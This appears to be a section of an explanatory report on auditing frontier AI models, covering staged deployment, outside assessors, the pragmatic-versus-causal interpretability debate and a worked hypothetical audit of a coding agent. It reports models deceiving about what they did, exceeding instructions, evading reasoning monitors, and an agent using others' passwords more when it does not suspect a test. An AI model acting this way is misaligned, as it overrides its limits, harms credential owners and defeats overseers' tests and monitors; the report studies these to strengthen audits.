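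OpenAI's later statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it is less certain how the model will behave. It relies more on the model's own good behaviour as access widens, which is also when a wrong conclusion from tests would do the most damage.

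Outside assessors have also begun to work with the full models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. If it uses trained features, it will face the proxy fidelity problem, but it can check its findings by intervening on the full model.

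Apollo will assess four claims about *subversion*, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions: training did not reward it, strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it in internal use, and any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Assessors can check all four against training records, test results and logs, without proving that the model lacks a mechanism for subversion. The last claim looks the least secure, because in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

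Earlier versions of a model are another kind of stand-in, which developers are tempted to rely on because the versions are so similar. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and more willing to go beyond its instructions. OpenAI cancelled its release less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. An argument that the new version was safe because the old one had passed would have been wrong on both points. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under the EU AI Act and a Californian law, applies to the models that the company has deployed externally and some that it uses internally, so evidence from any other version has to be extrapolated to these models.

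### Usefulness or causal evidence

Researchers disagree about what should count as evidence for a claim about a model's internals. Barez and colleagues use the term *pragmatic interpretability* for work that aims at immediate practical use without requiring a full account of the mechanism. On this view, researchers should judge a method by how much it helps with a measurable task, such as detecting harmful replies. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on causality in interpretability, that a claim needs causal evidence of the same kind as the claim.

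The best argument for the pragmatic view is that it exposes methods that don't work. An explanation can be readable and score well on faithfulness without helping anybody. Barez and colleagues report that current internal tools gave AI agents that audit other models no clear benefit over agents that only observe behaviour. Scores for reconstruction or faithfulness would not have revealed this. They also consider it intractable for now to train cross-layer transcoders for frontier models. Finally, they describe the argument that partial understanding with good behavioural safeguards may be enough for ordinary AI services, and that waiting for complete understanding would delay useful applications.

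Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a task doesn't show when that success will carry over. They distinguish three kinds of evidence, using a model that refuses harmful requests as an example.

| Evidence about refusal | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Certain activations predict whether the model refuses | Someone can read refusal from that layer | That layer computes refusal |
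| Changing the activations changes how often it refuses | The change works under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or it works on new jailbreaks |
| On one jailbroken prompt, a particular change would have caused refusal | The change would have worked on that prompt | It would work on other prompts |

Most interpretability results are of the first two kinds, but people often overstate them. This matters in practice because a *steering vector*, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction, often works on the examples they extracted it from but degrades on related tasks.

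Joshi and colleagues also use the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Two explanations of a model can likewise predict the same results on every test so far but different behaviour on untried inputs. The interventions researchers have made therefore limit what they can establish, and they should state which explanations the evidence leaves open.

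The guarantees of causal methods rest on assumptions, such as that the data contain separate changes in each concept. Joshi and colleagues accept that the practical question is whether these assumptions hold in deployment, so a pragmatist can object that causal methods only shift the difficulty to checking them. The successive accounts of group operations also show that careful causal work can be incomplete. But when the inputs change, an auditor can at least use the stated assumptions to decide what to check, which is not possible with a score on a proxy task. Joshi and colleagues call causal methods complementary to the pragmatic approach.

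Much of the disagreement goes away once the claim is specific. If a developer claims that a monitor catches 95% of harmful replies, the developer can measure that continuously on live traffic, and the mechanism hardly matters. But no ordinary task can test the claim that a model has no mechanism for deception, and planted mechanisms test it only indirectly. The causal standard is the right one for that claim, but an auditor can't meet it for a frontier model with current methods.

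### A worked audit

In a hypothetical audit of a coding agent, the developer wants to claim that the agent doesn't use other people's passwords, a fault that OpenAI has found in audits of real models. The auditor has full access to the agent and writes 600 test tasks, each with someone else's password within reach. The agent uses the password in 30 of them, or 5%.

The auditor then builds a reduced model by replacing the target's multilayer perceptrons with transcoders. The reduced model runs on the recorded context just before each decision, which keeps the two models' sessions from drifting apart. It reproduces 21 of the target's 30 misuses and adds 6 that the target didn't commit. The two models therefore agree on 585 of the 600 tasks, or 97.5%, but the reduced model reproduces only 70% of the misuses.

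In the reduced model, the auditor finds a feature that is active when the text indicates that a password belongs to someone else. The feature lowers the chance that the agent uses the password. The auditor then suppresses the corresponding direction in the target on 200 new tasks, and misuse rises from 10 cases to 80. Suppressing random directions of the same size gives about 12 cases.

The auditor also looks in the reduced model for a path from features for "this is a test" to the decision about the password, and finds none. But the reduced model has missed a connection that affects misuse. When the auditor suppresses the target's own representation of being tested, misuse on the original 600 tasks rises from 30 cases to 54, while suppressing random directions leaves it at about 30.

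Finally, the auditor replays 3,000 recorded sessions from real use with simulated tool responses. The target misuses a password in none of them.

| Check | Claim it licenses | Claim it doesn't license |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced model agrees with the target on 97.5% of test decisions | The two usually make the same choice on these tests | The reduced model explains the target's failures |
| Suppressing the ownership feature in the target raises misuse | The target uses this information on tasks like these | Nothing else prevents or causes misuse |
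| No path from test recognition in the reduced model | The search found none in the reduced model | The target behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Suppressing test recognition in the target raises misuse | The test rate may be too low as an estimate for real use | The real rate is 9% |
| No misuse in 3,000 replayed sessions | The rate is below about 0.1% on such sessions, if the simulation is realistic | The rate stays there when the users change |

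The clean replay is weak evidence if few sessions gave the agent a chance to misuse a password. Suppose someone else's password was within reach in only 60 of the 3,000 sessions. With no misuse in those 60, the auditor can say only that the agent misuses a password in fewer than about 5% of such sessions, which is no better than the rate on the tests. If a new group of customers leaves passwords within reach in 20% of sessions instead of 2%, the upper limit on misuse across all sessions rises from 0.1% to about 1%. The auditor can tighten these limits by searching the logs for passwords and replaying more of the sessions that contain one.

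If the developer then releases a 4-bit copy, the developer has to rerun the replay on it, because quantisation can change behaviour that the average scores don't measure. To keep the claim about the ownership feature, the developer also has to repeat the interventions.

In this audit, the auditor used the reduced model to find where to intervene in the target. The developer could use the ownership feature in a monitor and measure how many misuses the monitor catches on live traffic. The developer can't make the original claim that the agent doesn't use other people's passwords, since the agent used them in 30 of the 600 test tasks.
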